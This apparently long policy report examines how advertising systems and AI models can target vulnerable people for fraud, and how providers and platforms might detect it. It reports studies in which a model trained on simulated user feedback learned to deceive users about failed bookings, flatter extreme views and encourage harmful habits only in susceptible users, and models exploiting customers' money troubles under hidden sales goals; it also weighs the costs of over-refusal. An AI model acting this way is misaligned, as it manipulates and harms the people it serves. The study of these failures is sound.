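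In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, Facebook's owner, in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, people who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to each user's interests. Reuters gives no figure for how many more. Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which earned the company about $7 billion a year.

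Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other suspected fraudsters more to advertise, to discourage them. This probably reduces the number of scam advertisements, but it could also concentrate the rest on the people most likely to respond. Suppose an advertisement's auction score is its bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, and it needs a score of at least one cent to win. A scammer who bids $1 can reach both a person with a 4% chance of clicking and a person with a 1.5% chance. If a penalty halves the value of the bid, the scammer reaches only the first person. Meta told Reuters that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, but those results do not show who still saw the scams.

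The software can also help write the advertisement. Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, bought advertisements promising a 10% weekly return to see whether Meta would stop them. Meta's AI tool suggested ten variations, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and offered to spend his budget on whichever performed best. Horwitz had not asked to target people who were short of money. He declined the variations and ran his own version, and one reply came from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work.

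Meta said that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of its approach. They included a projection that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods. Meta called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate advertisements. It also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The article quotes Meta on revenue and enforcement, but not on whether people who click on scams see more of them.

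After the reports, two US senators called for an investigation, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, and the European Commission asked the company how it manages the risk of scam advertisements. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026. According to KTVU's *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads*, the county alleges Meta's algorithms identify vulnerable users, such as those who have clicked on suspicious links, and deliberately show them more scams. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the state Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company knowingly used people's data to help advertisers reach vulnerable consumers.

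These lawsuits are weak independent evidence. The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* notes that the county's complaint draws on documents Reuters first reported. Rhode Island cites the same reporting. The lawsuits mainly add the claim that Meta acted knowingly or deliberately. Ordinary personalisation could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it, though Meta's staff evidently knew about the pattern by the time they wrote the documents.

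*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta calls the case "unfounded" and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. Removing advertisements protects everyone who would have seen them, but it doesn't change how the software distributes the rest. Meta could ignore clicks on suspected scams when predicting a person's interests, even when it isn't certain enough to ban the advertiser.

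### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that a language model can learn this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the updated model.

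They used four settings. At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit.

| Setting | What the user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or overspending | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
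| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | An answer to a question that revealed the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one of the therapy conversations, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for more gambling. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to do it unnoticed.

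The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the others appropriate advice.

How the researchers selected conversations may help explain how so few users could have this effect. In most runs, each round included 160 conversations per scenario, so the top sixteenth, used as positive examples, was ten conversations. If three of the 160 users were susceptible and gave the highest ratings, they could supply three of those ten. A small group can therefore influence training much more than its share of users suggests.

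Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of it. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer them away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy setting, the filter removed the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

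The experiment involved no real people, and some of its settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool never worked, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then gave better ratings. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by current standards.

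The researchers ran follow-up tests to address the objection that the user descriptions practically told the model who was gullible. In one test, the only difference between the two groups' descriptions was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. In another test, both groups began with identical descriptions and messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

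However, half of the users in these follow-up tests were susceptible. If only 2% were, a hint from the conversation would be much less useful, because most people who gave it would not be susceptible. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on how common susceptible users are. They showed that a model can target a 2% minority when the cues are clear, and that it can find its own cues when half of users are susceptible, but not that it can find its own cues when only 2% are.

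Some real assistants remember earlier conversations, which might give them better cues to a user's susceptibility than a single conversation provides. Those conversations may mention a divorce, a diagnosis or months of worry about rent. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours training models on individual preferences but accepts that such a model could learn which emotional appeals work best on each person.

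### Deployed assistants and companion chatbots

Developers retrain deployed models on user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes repeated retraining on new batches of feedback as common practice, and Williams and colleagues cite an interview with the head of Replika, a companion chatbot, as one example. There is some evidence that this can go wrong. *LLM Hypnosis* points to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. That disclosure concerned how ChatGPT treated its users generally, so it is better evidence of mild flattery that gets good feedback from almost everyone than of targeting susceptible people.

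The main experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* found that a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary users could make a model give false information to others. A fraudster might use this method to teach an assistant that his fake investment company is genuine, though the researchers did not test that.

The best-documented death involving a companion chatbot and a cognitively impaired adult does not show learned targeting. Reuters reported in August 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had had a stroke and was becoming confused. A Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie flirted with him, told him she was real and gave him an address in New York. His wife thought someone was luring him there to rob him. He fell on his way to the train in March 2025 and died three days later.

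Meta's rules allowed chatbots to flirt with adults and did not prohibit them from claiming to be real people. Current and former employees told Reuters that the company had stressed getting people to use its chatbots more, and two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. These decisions could explain what happened even if the chatbot treated every user the same way. They also show that a company can endanger susceptible people through rules meant to increase engagement, even without training its chatbots on user feedback.

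No public evidence shows that a deployed assistant has learned from feedback to treat susceptible users worse. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely have the conversations and ratings they would need to check.

There is clearer evidence that current models will use a customer's troubles against the customer when a business gives the models a sales goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one conversation, an airline passenger with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

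Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money trouble. The basic instruction asked them only to get the customer to choose a particular option, so they used the customer's troubles without being told to. But across the nine open-weight models, saying "I have nobody in my life to talk this through with" had no clear effect, and customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

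Two recent OpenAI models showed no such targeting, so the behaviour is avoidable. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the business's choice. GPT-5.4 mini promoted it in about a third of replies, but was less likely to use a customer's finances as a sales argument when the customer was short of money. The conversations were invented and only one reply long, and the researchers did not test whether real customers would follow the advice. The study also did not compare models before and after training on user feedback, so it cannot show where the behaviour came from.

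### Why average scores hide targeting

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 1,000 conversations, 20 of them with susceptible users. If the chatbot harms half of those 20 and nobody else, the harm rate is 50% in the susceptible group but only 1% overall. If it was already giving bad advice to 3% of all users, the overall rate would rise to about 4%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large between two tests of 1,000 conversations.

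Comparing conversations with 100 susceptible users to conversations with 100 similar users who are not susceptible would make the problem obvious. About 50 of the susceptible users would receive harmful advice, compared with about three of the others. The developer would learn far more about this problem from these 200 conversations than from 2,000 with randomly chosen users.

Standard tests may not include any susceptible users. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety data to the training improved models' scores on these tests but did not make them much less harmful in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on the scores could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

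Jiang and colleagues designed their test to avoid this problem. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then measured how much more often the model exploited what the customer had said once it had a sales goal, and compared the increase for the two versions:

targeting effect = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

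The effect is how much a sales goal increased the share of replies that exploited the vulnerable customer's statement, minus the increase for the other customer's statement. The subtraction removes any general rise in pushiness. For the open-weight models, the effect was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. For the newest Gemini model in the study, it was about 20 points for each.

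A developer could use the same formula to test the effects of user feedback, with 0 for the model before feedback training and 1 for the model after it. No developer appears to have published such a test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, measures how often a model manipulates people and whether it changes what they believe and do. It compares results across finance, health and public policy, and across the United States, Britain and India. These comparisons could miss a model that manipulates only a small minority in every country.

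Using another AI model to detect exploitation is also unreliable. Jiang and colleagues asked several models to judge whether sales replies exploited the customer's situation. The best were right about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 83% when they could read both the customer's message and the reply, but they missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable. The researchers suggest this may be because comforting and exploitative sentences often use the same words.

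Matched tests also work only if the tester chooses the right cue. A test that compares widows with married women would miss a model that had learned to target people who like red. Developers can search the training conversations for small groups of users who gave unusually high ratings, then read the advice those users received. Outside testers usually lack the conversations and ratings needed to do this.

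## Whether AI developers and platforms should detect and refuse targeting

A fraudster who asks a hosted AI system to find lonely widows has to send his request through a company's servers. The company can refuse the request, record it or close his account. Epsilon had a similar chance to stop fraud when clients gave it samples of their letters, but its staff sold those clients names anyway.

### What providers forbid

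Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains the most specific ban on exploiting vulnerable people. It forbids users of Claude to exploit anyone on the basis of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and gives pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection as examples. Some predatory lending is legal, so the ban covers more than fraud. The policy also forbids users to compile dossiers on people in order to harm them. Whether a user may profile a widow therefore depends on what he plans to do with the profile, and a user who plans to harm her is unlikely to tell Claude.

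Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* has a broader rule that bars users from having an agent build profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances", whatever the purpose. Read literally, this would stop a bereavement charity from having an agent sort its members by how recently they lost someone. Anthropic offers the rule as an illustration of its main policy and may not enforce it so strictly, but a cautious charity could not rely on lenient enforcement.

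OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban scams and any attempt to "exploit people's vulnerabilities". OpenAI also forbids users to profile people's private information without authorisation, or to classify people by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. A bank that used an OpenAI model to spot customers with signs of dementia might break that rule while trying to protect them. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case.

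Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans fraud, scams and tracking people without their consent, but has no clause on age, disability or circumstances. Defrauding a confused widower still breaks the policy. The missing clause matters more earlier, when a user is compiling a list of targets and has not yet deceived anyone.

Developers of open-weight models promise less. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the model that invented phone numbers in Squire's scam conversations, requires users to obey the law. Its other conditions are commercial. For example, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once its corporate group earns more than $20 million in a year.

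DeepSeek's earlier licence (DeepSeek, 2023) forbade users to exploit a group's vulnerabilities "based on their age, social, physical or mental characteristics". The clause applied only where physical or psychological harm was likely, so a purely financial loss might not have counted. In 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 models under the MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The MIT licence is a standard software licence with no limits on use. A fraudster would have ignored the earlier restrictions, but the old licence also obliged companies hosting the model to impose them on their customers.

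### What each safeguard can see

Developers train models on examples of harmful requests so that they learn to decline similar ones. A model trained this way usually assesses only the current conversation, so if a scammer compiles a list of targets in one conversation and drafts love letters to them in another, each may look harmless. Whether a model refuses can also depend on the product built around it, as Chen and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

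Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that work alongside the model. These are versions of Claude that check conversations as they happen, each for one kind of misuse. When a classifier detects a likely problem, the system can steer Claude's reply with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether. A classifier receives much the same text as the model, so it also has trouble detecting a fraud spread over several conversations.

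Account monitoring is well suited to detecting the profiling of potential victims because it can connect separate interactions. Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. An agent that reads one obituary, one property record and one phone listing has done nothing unusual, but an account whose agent does the same for 300 widows stands out. When Anthropic launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it used such summaries to identify suspicious users, and people reviewed each case before the company acted.

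The provider sees less when someone reaches the model through another company's app. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* explains that a business building on Claude can choose to send a scrambled ID for each user, which helps Anthropic trace a violation to one person. Without IDs, a fraudster's 300 requests arrive mixed with the app's other requests.

Some business customers also want Anthropic to keep no records. Under zero data retention, its systems analyse prompts and replies and then discard them, which makes it hard to notice a pattern that builds up over weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a newer arrangement in which the customer stores the records and receives the alerts, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. That could help a bank catch a dishonest employee, but it would have done little to stop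 Epsilon, where the alerts might have gone to the managers who were selling the lists.

As a last resort, a developer can ban an account. According to Anthropic's *System trust reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or about 11%. The share of all bans that were mistaken is probably lower than 11%, because people wrongly banned have more reason to appeal. It is probably higher than the 0.4% of bans that Anthropic reversed, because some people wrongly banned will have given up. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure how many fraudsters Anthropic caught or missed.

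A banned fraudster can try to open another account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a gentler approach for Gemini, in which users with confirmed violations get a notice and repeat offenders face further consequences. A notice may correct a careless user, but a fraudster learns from it which requests to reword.

### What social, dating and advertising platforms can see

A model provider might see a request for affectionate messages in the voice of Johnny Depp, which could come from a fraudster, a fan or a comedy writer. A social media platform sees an account in Depp's name writing privately to women in their seventies. The platform knows little about how the fraudster chose them, but it knows who the account contacted, how many replied and how many blocked it.

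These patterns can reveal targeting even if nobody reads a message. Suppose 10% of the people on a dating service are widowed. A new account that wrote to 40 people at random would reach about four widowed people. If 20 of the 40 are widowed, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The account might still belong to a widower who hopes to meet someone with a similar experience, so the service would want further evidence, such as the same photographs on several accounts or an early request to move to another app.

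Contact patterns are especially useful because, as Gressel and colleagues found, the messages often look innocent enough to pass moderation tools. A company that runs an encrypted service cannot read messages, but it may still be able to see that a week-old account has written to 200 strangers. Once the conversation moves to another company's app, the first company can no longer follow it, and the second sees only two people chatting.

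To detect that an account favours widows, a dating service has to know which members are widowed. Some members will have said so in their profiles, but the service would have to infer loneliness or memory problems, and would then hold the kind of list a fraudster would pay for. It could avoid gathering much of this information by looking at how an account behaves towards everyone and limiting how many strangers any new account can write to.

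Advertising platforms have more information than either, because they know who paid for an advertisement, who saw it and who clicked. Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices. Leaving aside those higher prices, the 95% threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest business does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one continue. But an honest business can appeal against a ban, while a person who has wired savings to a fake investment firm may never get them back.

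### How often models refuse to help with fraud

The largest test of whether AI models refuse to help with fraud comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company bosses. Police and policy experts helped make the scenarios realistic. Each scenario took the model through six stages of a fraud, from planning and gathering information about targets to avoiding detection and expanding the operation, with two requests at each stage.

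The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations, each five times, and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 6. In 88.5% of replies, the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately. The rest were drafts that needed more work. The model gave more help with requests that sounded innocent than with openly criminal ones, but even then it seldom produced anything ready to use.

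Two of the 14 were open-weight models that others had retrained to remove their safeguards. They produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of replies, compared with about 4.4% for the other 12 when every set-up is counted equally. Some of the retrained models' safety training had survived in an odd form. When asked to invent life stories for fake dating profiles, one supplied the material but also advised the user to be authentic and honest.

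The overall refusal rate may make the industry look better than it is. The researchers ran several models at more than one level of reasoning, and 17 of the 30 set-ups they list were versions of Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave criminals the least help of any model, so a sample with fewer Claude set-ups might have produced more usable replies. The grading model also agreed with human experts somewhat less well than the experts agreed with one another on whether a reply was usable.

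Several models complied far more often in Heiding and Lermen's test, which focused on scams targeting older people. They sent 40 prompts to each of six models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four types of prompt. There were only ten prompts of each type, so that could mean as few as seven replies.

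The two studies set different tasks. Heiding and Lermen counted any phishing message as a failure, even one with a disclaimer, while Mai and colleagues asked whether a reply would be useful in practice at some stage of a longer fraud. Models may well write a short scam email readily but give little help with the rest. A fraudster can also repeat a refused request or try another company's model. If each attempt independently had a 5.6% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one usable reply about two-thirds of the time. This is only a rough guide, because a model may refuse some requests every time.

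All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and neither study gave a model the tools to carry out a fraud. Mai and colleagues reserved their top two grades for replies that built such tools, and very few replies qualified. This result is a poor guide to current agents, which can work through long tasks on their own.

Newer work suggests that developers cannot rely on models to refuse once they have a role to play. In Squire's marketplace scams, the buyer paid in 61% of conversations, so the models playing the seller must have carried out the fraud at least that often. Chen and colleagues used models with ordinary web search to profile named people and met no refusals. But Squire's models did not look for their victims, and the people Chen and colleagues profiled were volunteers. A more relevant test would give an agent web search and a fictional town, ask it for lonely residents with savings,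 and record whether it refused, asked why or produced a list.

### Telling a charity from a fraudster

Suppose a charity, a social worker and a fraudster each ask an AI assistant to find isolated older people in the same district. The charity wants to offer lifts to a lunch club, and the social worker has to decide whom to visit before a heatwave. All three might type the same sentence, and an honest user has no particular reason to add an explanation.

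The details users ask for are limited evidence of whether they intend fraud. A fraudster and a charity seeking bequests both want to know who owns a house. Whether a woman's children live nearby matters to a fraudster because they might interfere, and to a social worker because they might help. Heiding and Lermen make the same point about phishing, where honest and malicious messages can be identical, so nobody can reliably judge intent from the content alone.

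The user's next request is often more revealing. The charity will probably ask for a leaflet that gives its name and telephone number, while the fraudster will ask for a message that hides who he is. A request to deceive the people on the list is much better evidence than the list itself, but by then the assistant may already have supplied the names. The fraudster can also write the messages with a different company's model, so that neither provider sees both requests.

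A longer conversation sometimes gives a model enough evidence to infer harmful intent. Mai and colleagues quote the reasoning of one model that concluded from earlier messages that the user was probably planning a crime, and refused a request for tools to gather information discreetly. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model answered it, noting only that the tools also had honest uses.

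Requests from researchers and investigators may look like requests from fraudsters. Langton and colleagues in effect compiled a very large list of people likely to pay again, and DeLiema and colleagues wrote to households because someone there had sent money to a fraudster. A system that refused every request of this kind would have obstructed some of the best research on chronic victims.

### Why rare misuse produces so many false flags

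Even a good detector will mostly flag honest people if targeting requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 900 correct flags and 99,990 false positives, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Reviewing all 100,890 flags at five minutes each would take staff about 8,400 hours.

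Requiring a second signal of equal quality would greatly reduce the number of false flags, provided that it is independent of the first. The second signal would catch 90% of the 900 malicious requests already flagged, leaving 810, and wrongly flag 1% of the 99,990 legitimate ones, leaving about 1,000. Staff would then have about 1,810 requests to review, 45% of them malicious, and could finish in about 150 hours. The provider would miss 190 of the 1,000 malicious requests, compared with 100 with only one signal.

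Independence is hard to achieve, because two filters that both react to words such as "widow" and "lives alone" will make many of the same mistakes. If a fifth of the honest requests that the first filter flagged also set off the second, about 20,000 false positives would remain, and only one flag in 26 would be correct. A better second signal would come from a different source, such as a new account's link to a banned one, or the same account's request for a romantic message under a false name. A report from a dating service about the same person would be better still, but it would require two companies to share information about a suspect who may be innocent.

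A large provider handles far more than the 10 million requests in this example, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them are malicious. If malicious requests were ten times as common as assumed here, about 8% of the requests flagged by the first filter alone would be malicious.

### The case for a duty

The people on a fraudster's list take no part in the fraudster's conversation with the AI, so they cannot object to it, correct it or choose a more careful provider. Some have dementia and would not recognise the fraud even after paying. This is the strongest reason to expect the provider to act, as it may be the only party able to step in before anyone contacts them.

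Looking for targeting would also cost providers fairly little, because large developers already run filters and monitor accounts for other kinds of misuse and could extend those systems. There is still some expense. Anthropic notes that its classifiers have to handle trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, while keeping computing costs down and leaving harmless users alone. But if providers don't look for targeting, much of the cost of the fraud falls on the people who can least afford it.

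Providers are also often well placed to notice fraud. Relatives and banks usually see only part of it, but a provider whose model researches the victim, writes the messages and translates the replies can follow most of it as it develops. A provider that sees this much and could easily intervene has more responsibility than a shop that sells a fraudster a pen.

Heiding and Lermen would make monitoring compulsory and let victims claim compensation for losses caused by inadequate safeguards, because voluntary efforts vary so much between companies. Their own results support the concern about variation. A careful provider prevents less fraud if fraudsters can easily switch to a careless one.

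**Displacement to open-weight models.** One objection to refusal is that a fraudster refused by one company can download a model that nobody monitors. This objection is hard to answer for a well-organised network with technical staff. But fraudsters do not always switch. The scam workers in Gressel and colleagues' interviews relied on ChatGPT, although capable open-weight models were already available. OpenAI has also repeatedly found scammers on its service, according to its threat reports.

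Very large models are also hard to download and run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Most fraudsters would have to use it through a hosting company, which could monitor requests much as OpenAI does. Moonshot AI could ask for such monitoring in the agreements it already requires from large hosts. This monitoring would not reach smaller models that fraudsters can run themselves, and even one as old as Llama 3 is accurate enough for a fraudster looking for people who live alone. A duty to refuse would therefore do more to slow down and expose less capable fraudsters than to stop the best-equipped ones.

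**Surveillance of users.** People tell assistants about their parents' illnesses, their debts and their marriages. To detect targeting, a provider has to scan these conversations with software, and employees may read some of them. In the worked example, staff would read nearly 100,000 innocent requests if the provider used a single filter, and about 1,000 if it used two independent signals.

That is a good reason not to send conversations to staff just because one filter flagged them. Limiting staff review does not remove the objection, since software still examines everything and the provider may have to keep records for longer. A provider could reduce the intrusion by looking mainly for bulk activity, which would flag an agent working through a whole district but not a woman asking about one lonely neighbour.

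**Harm to people who serve older adults.** A refusal delays a social worker and may lead a small charity to give up on a useful tool. Older people then lose help, and nobody records that a safeguard caused the loss. Broad rules against profiling make this more likely. Anthropic's ban on surveillance partly deals with the problem by exempting analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a bank account. The exemption is less useful to a charity trying to reach people it has never met, because they cannot have agreed to the analysis.

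This objection seems strong enough to rule out refusing every request that mentions age, isolation or bereavement. It is a much weaker argument against refusing users who want to deceive the people on the list, for example by posing as a friend of someone's dead husband, because a legitimate service such as a lunch club doesn't need to deceive the people it contacts.

**The evidence that AI helps fraudsters is weak.** Mai and colleagues conclude that the models they tested gave criminals fairly little useful information. No published study has shown that AI can predict from someone's posts whether they will pay a fraudster, and the criminals in developers' threat reports mostly used AI to write and translate. Safeguards may therefore burden honest users to prevent something that seldom happens.

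But Mai and colleagues measured information, and relied on experts' judgement of what an ordinary web search would have found. A fraudster who uses a model to profile 10,000 strangers may learn only what he could have found by searching for each of them himself, but he saves labour. At about an hour each, profiling them by hand would take 10,000 hours. A test of whether a model's answer is better than a web search could miss this saving.

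The evidence supports a duty to refuse when a user plainly intends to exploit or deceive the people he wants to find, and to examine requests more closely when someone profiles private individuals in bulk by age, loneliness or money trouble. It is still too thin to support a broader duty to refuse any request that touches on vulnerability. For most other requests, a milder response than refusal would do less harm.

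### Responses short of refusal

The table compares refusing a flagged request with asking the user's purpose, using the flags from the base-rate example. It assumes that each malicious request the provider helps with leads to $1,000 in losses. Refusing would prevent a fifth of those losses, but asking would prevent only a twentieth, because most fraudsters would lie. For an honest user, a refusal costs $20 in extra work and a question costs 25 cents in time. All these amounts are invented.

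| | One signal | Two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Honest requests flagged | 99,990 | 1,000 |
| Losses prevented by refusing | $180,000 | $162,000 |
| Cost to honest users of refusing | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Losses prevented by asking | $45,000 | $40,500 |
| Cost to honest users of asking | $25,000 | $250 |

With one signal, refusing does far more harm than good, while asking has a small net benefit. With two, refusing is clearly better, but that could change if fraudsters switched to another model. If nearly all of them did, so that a refusal prevented only 2% of the losses, refusing on two signals would save $16,200 and cost honest users $20,000.

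The table leaves out the risk that asking about a user's purpose could help a fraudster. Models tend to be more helpful when a request sounds innocent, so a fraudster who answers that he works for a charity might get a better list than if the assistant had never asked. The assistant should therefore fit its help to the stated purpose. If he says he is planning a lunch club, it can help with the venue, the leaflet and an approach to the council without naming anyone. Asking also gives the provider a record to compare with later requests. If a user claims to work for a charity on Monday and asks for romantic messages on Thursday, the two requests together are a much better signal than either alone.

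Withholding names works well when the user has an honest purpose that doesn't require the assistant to provide them. A charity deciding where to run a minibus needs to know roughly how many people over 75 live alone in each neighbourhood, and a fraudster can't use those figures to telephone a particular person. A social worker usually has her clients' names already. The method fails if the user supplies the list and wants the assistant to sort it, as Epsilon's clients did with their customer records. In that case the harm comes from the ranking, so the assistant could ask whether the people on the list know about the analysis, or group them by the help they need without estimating how likely each is to respond.

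Limits on bulk use would hinder fraudsters more than they would hinder most charities. If an account could profile only 50 private individuals a day, a charity could profile 300 members in six days. A fraudster who wanted to score 100,000 people in 20 days would need 100 accounts. These would cost him only $2,000 at $20 each, but 100 accounts doing the same work are much easier to notice than one. The limit would not stop him from researching one wealthy widow in depth, which takes only one profile.

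Providers could also let trusted organisations do more. Anthropic already adjusts safeguards for verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners. A similar programme could cover adult social services, banks' fraud teams and researchers who study victims. Small charities might not have the staff to apply, so they would still need an assistant that asked sensible questions. Verifying an organisation's identity would not be enough. Epsilon was a large, well-known company and would probably have passed, so providers would also need to keep checking how approved users used their access.

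## What has worked in protecting older and vulnerable adults

A safeguard on one AI model can stop only fraud that uses that model. Once a fraudster reaches someone, the outcome depends on who notices and what they can do. A postal inspector can write to the victim, a volunteer can telephone, and a bank clerk can ask questions or delay the payment. Researchers have tested several of these measures, mostly against fraud by post and telephone.

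### Warning letters to known victims

US postal inspectors return the payments they intercept with a yellow "return to sender" sticker but no explanation, so the sender may assume the address was wrong and try again.

Langton and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether an explanation would stop people from paying again. They divided 2,857 addresses from intercepted payments into three groups and dropped those where mail came back undelivered, which left 2,253.

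One group got only their returned payments. The second also got a letter from the Postal Inspection Service saying that the payment had been going to a criminal operation and that the household might now be on a victim list. The back of the letter showed how to recognise a fraudulent offer. The third group got this letter with a brochure, then four more mailings two weeks apart, including a newspaper with other people's stories and a crossword. The later mailings encouraged people to see themselves as "fraud fighters". The researchers avoided calling recipients victims because earlier work suggested that the word threatens people's self-image and can make a warning backfire.

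For the next four months, inspectors recorded the addresses from which people again sent money to a fraudster. In the table, long-standing victims are those whose addresses also appeared in the databases seized from the four mail operations.

| | No warning | One letter | Repeated mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 766 | 763 | 724 |
| Addresses that paid again | 219 (28.6%) | 200 (26.2%) | 170 (23.5%) |
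| Long-standing victims who paid again | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Other repeat victims who paid again | 29.2% | 30.6% | 28.0% |
| People with one known payment who paid again | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of five percentage points for the repeated mailings (p = 0.029). If the mailings did nothing, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. The counts in the table are compatible with an effect from under one point to nearly ten. Chance could easily explain the 2.4-point difference for the single letter.

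Accounts of the trial give different figures for the relative reduction. The original report gives 17.9% for the repeated mailings, which is the five-point drop divided by the 28.6% of unwarned households that paid again. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) gives 22.4%, and a summary for social workers by Langton and DeLiema, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, gives 22%. Neither explains the calculation, but 22.4% matches the fall in the number of addresses that paid again, from 219 to 170. That comparison doesn't adjust for the repeated-mailings group having 42 fewer addresses, so 17.9% is the better figure. For the single letter, both methods give a little over 8%.

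The researchers had planned to monitor the mail for at least six months, but had to stop after four when the job of intercepting mail at JFK airport fell vacant. The last mailing went out in early May and monitoring ended in late July, so the trial covers only about two and a half months after the campaign. For the first six weeks of monitoring, households in the third group were still getting a reminder every fortnight. The mailings may have changed how people judged offers, or people may have just had a recent reminder at hand when the next prize letter came. If the effect depended on a recent reminder, it would probably fade soon after the mailings stopped.

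One flaw would instead make the warnings look less effective than they were. People had probably posted some of the payments intercepted in late March before they received the warnings.

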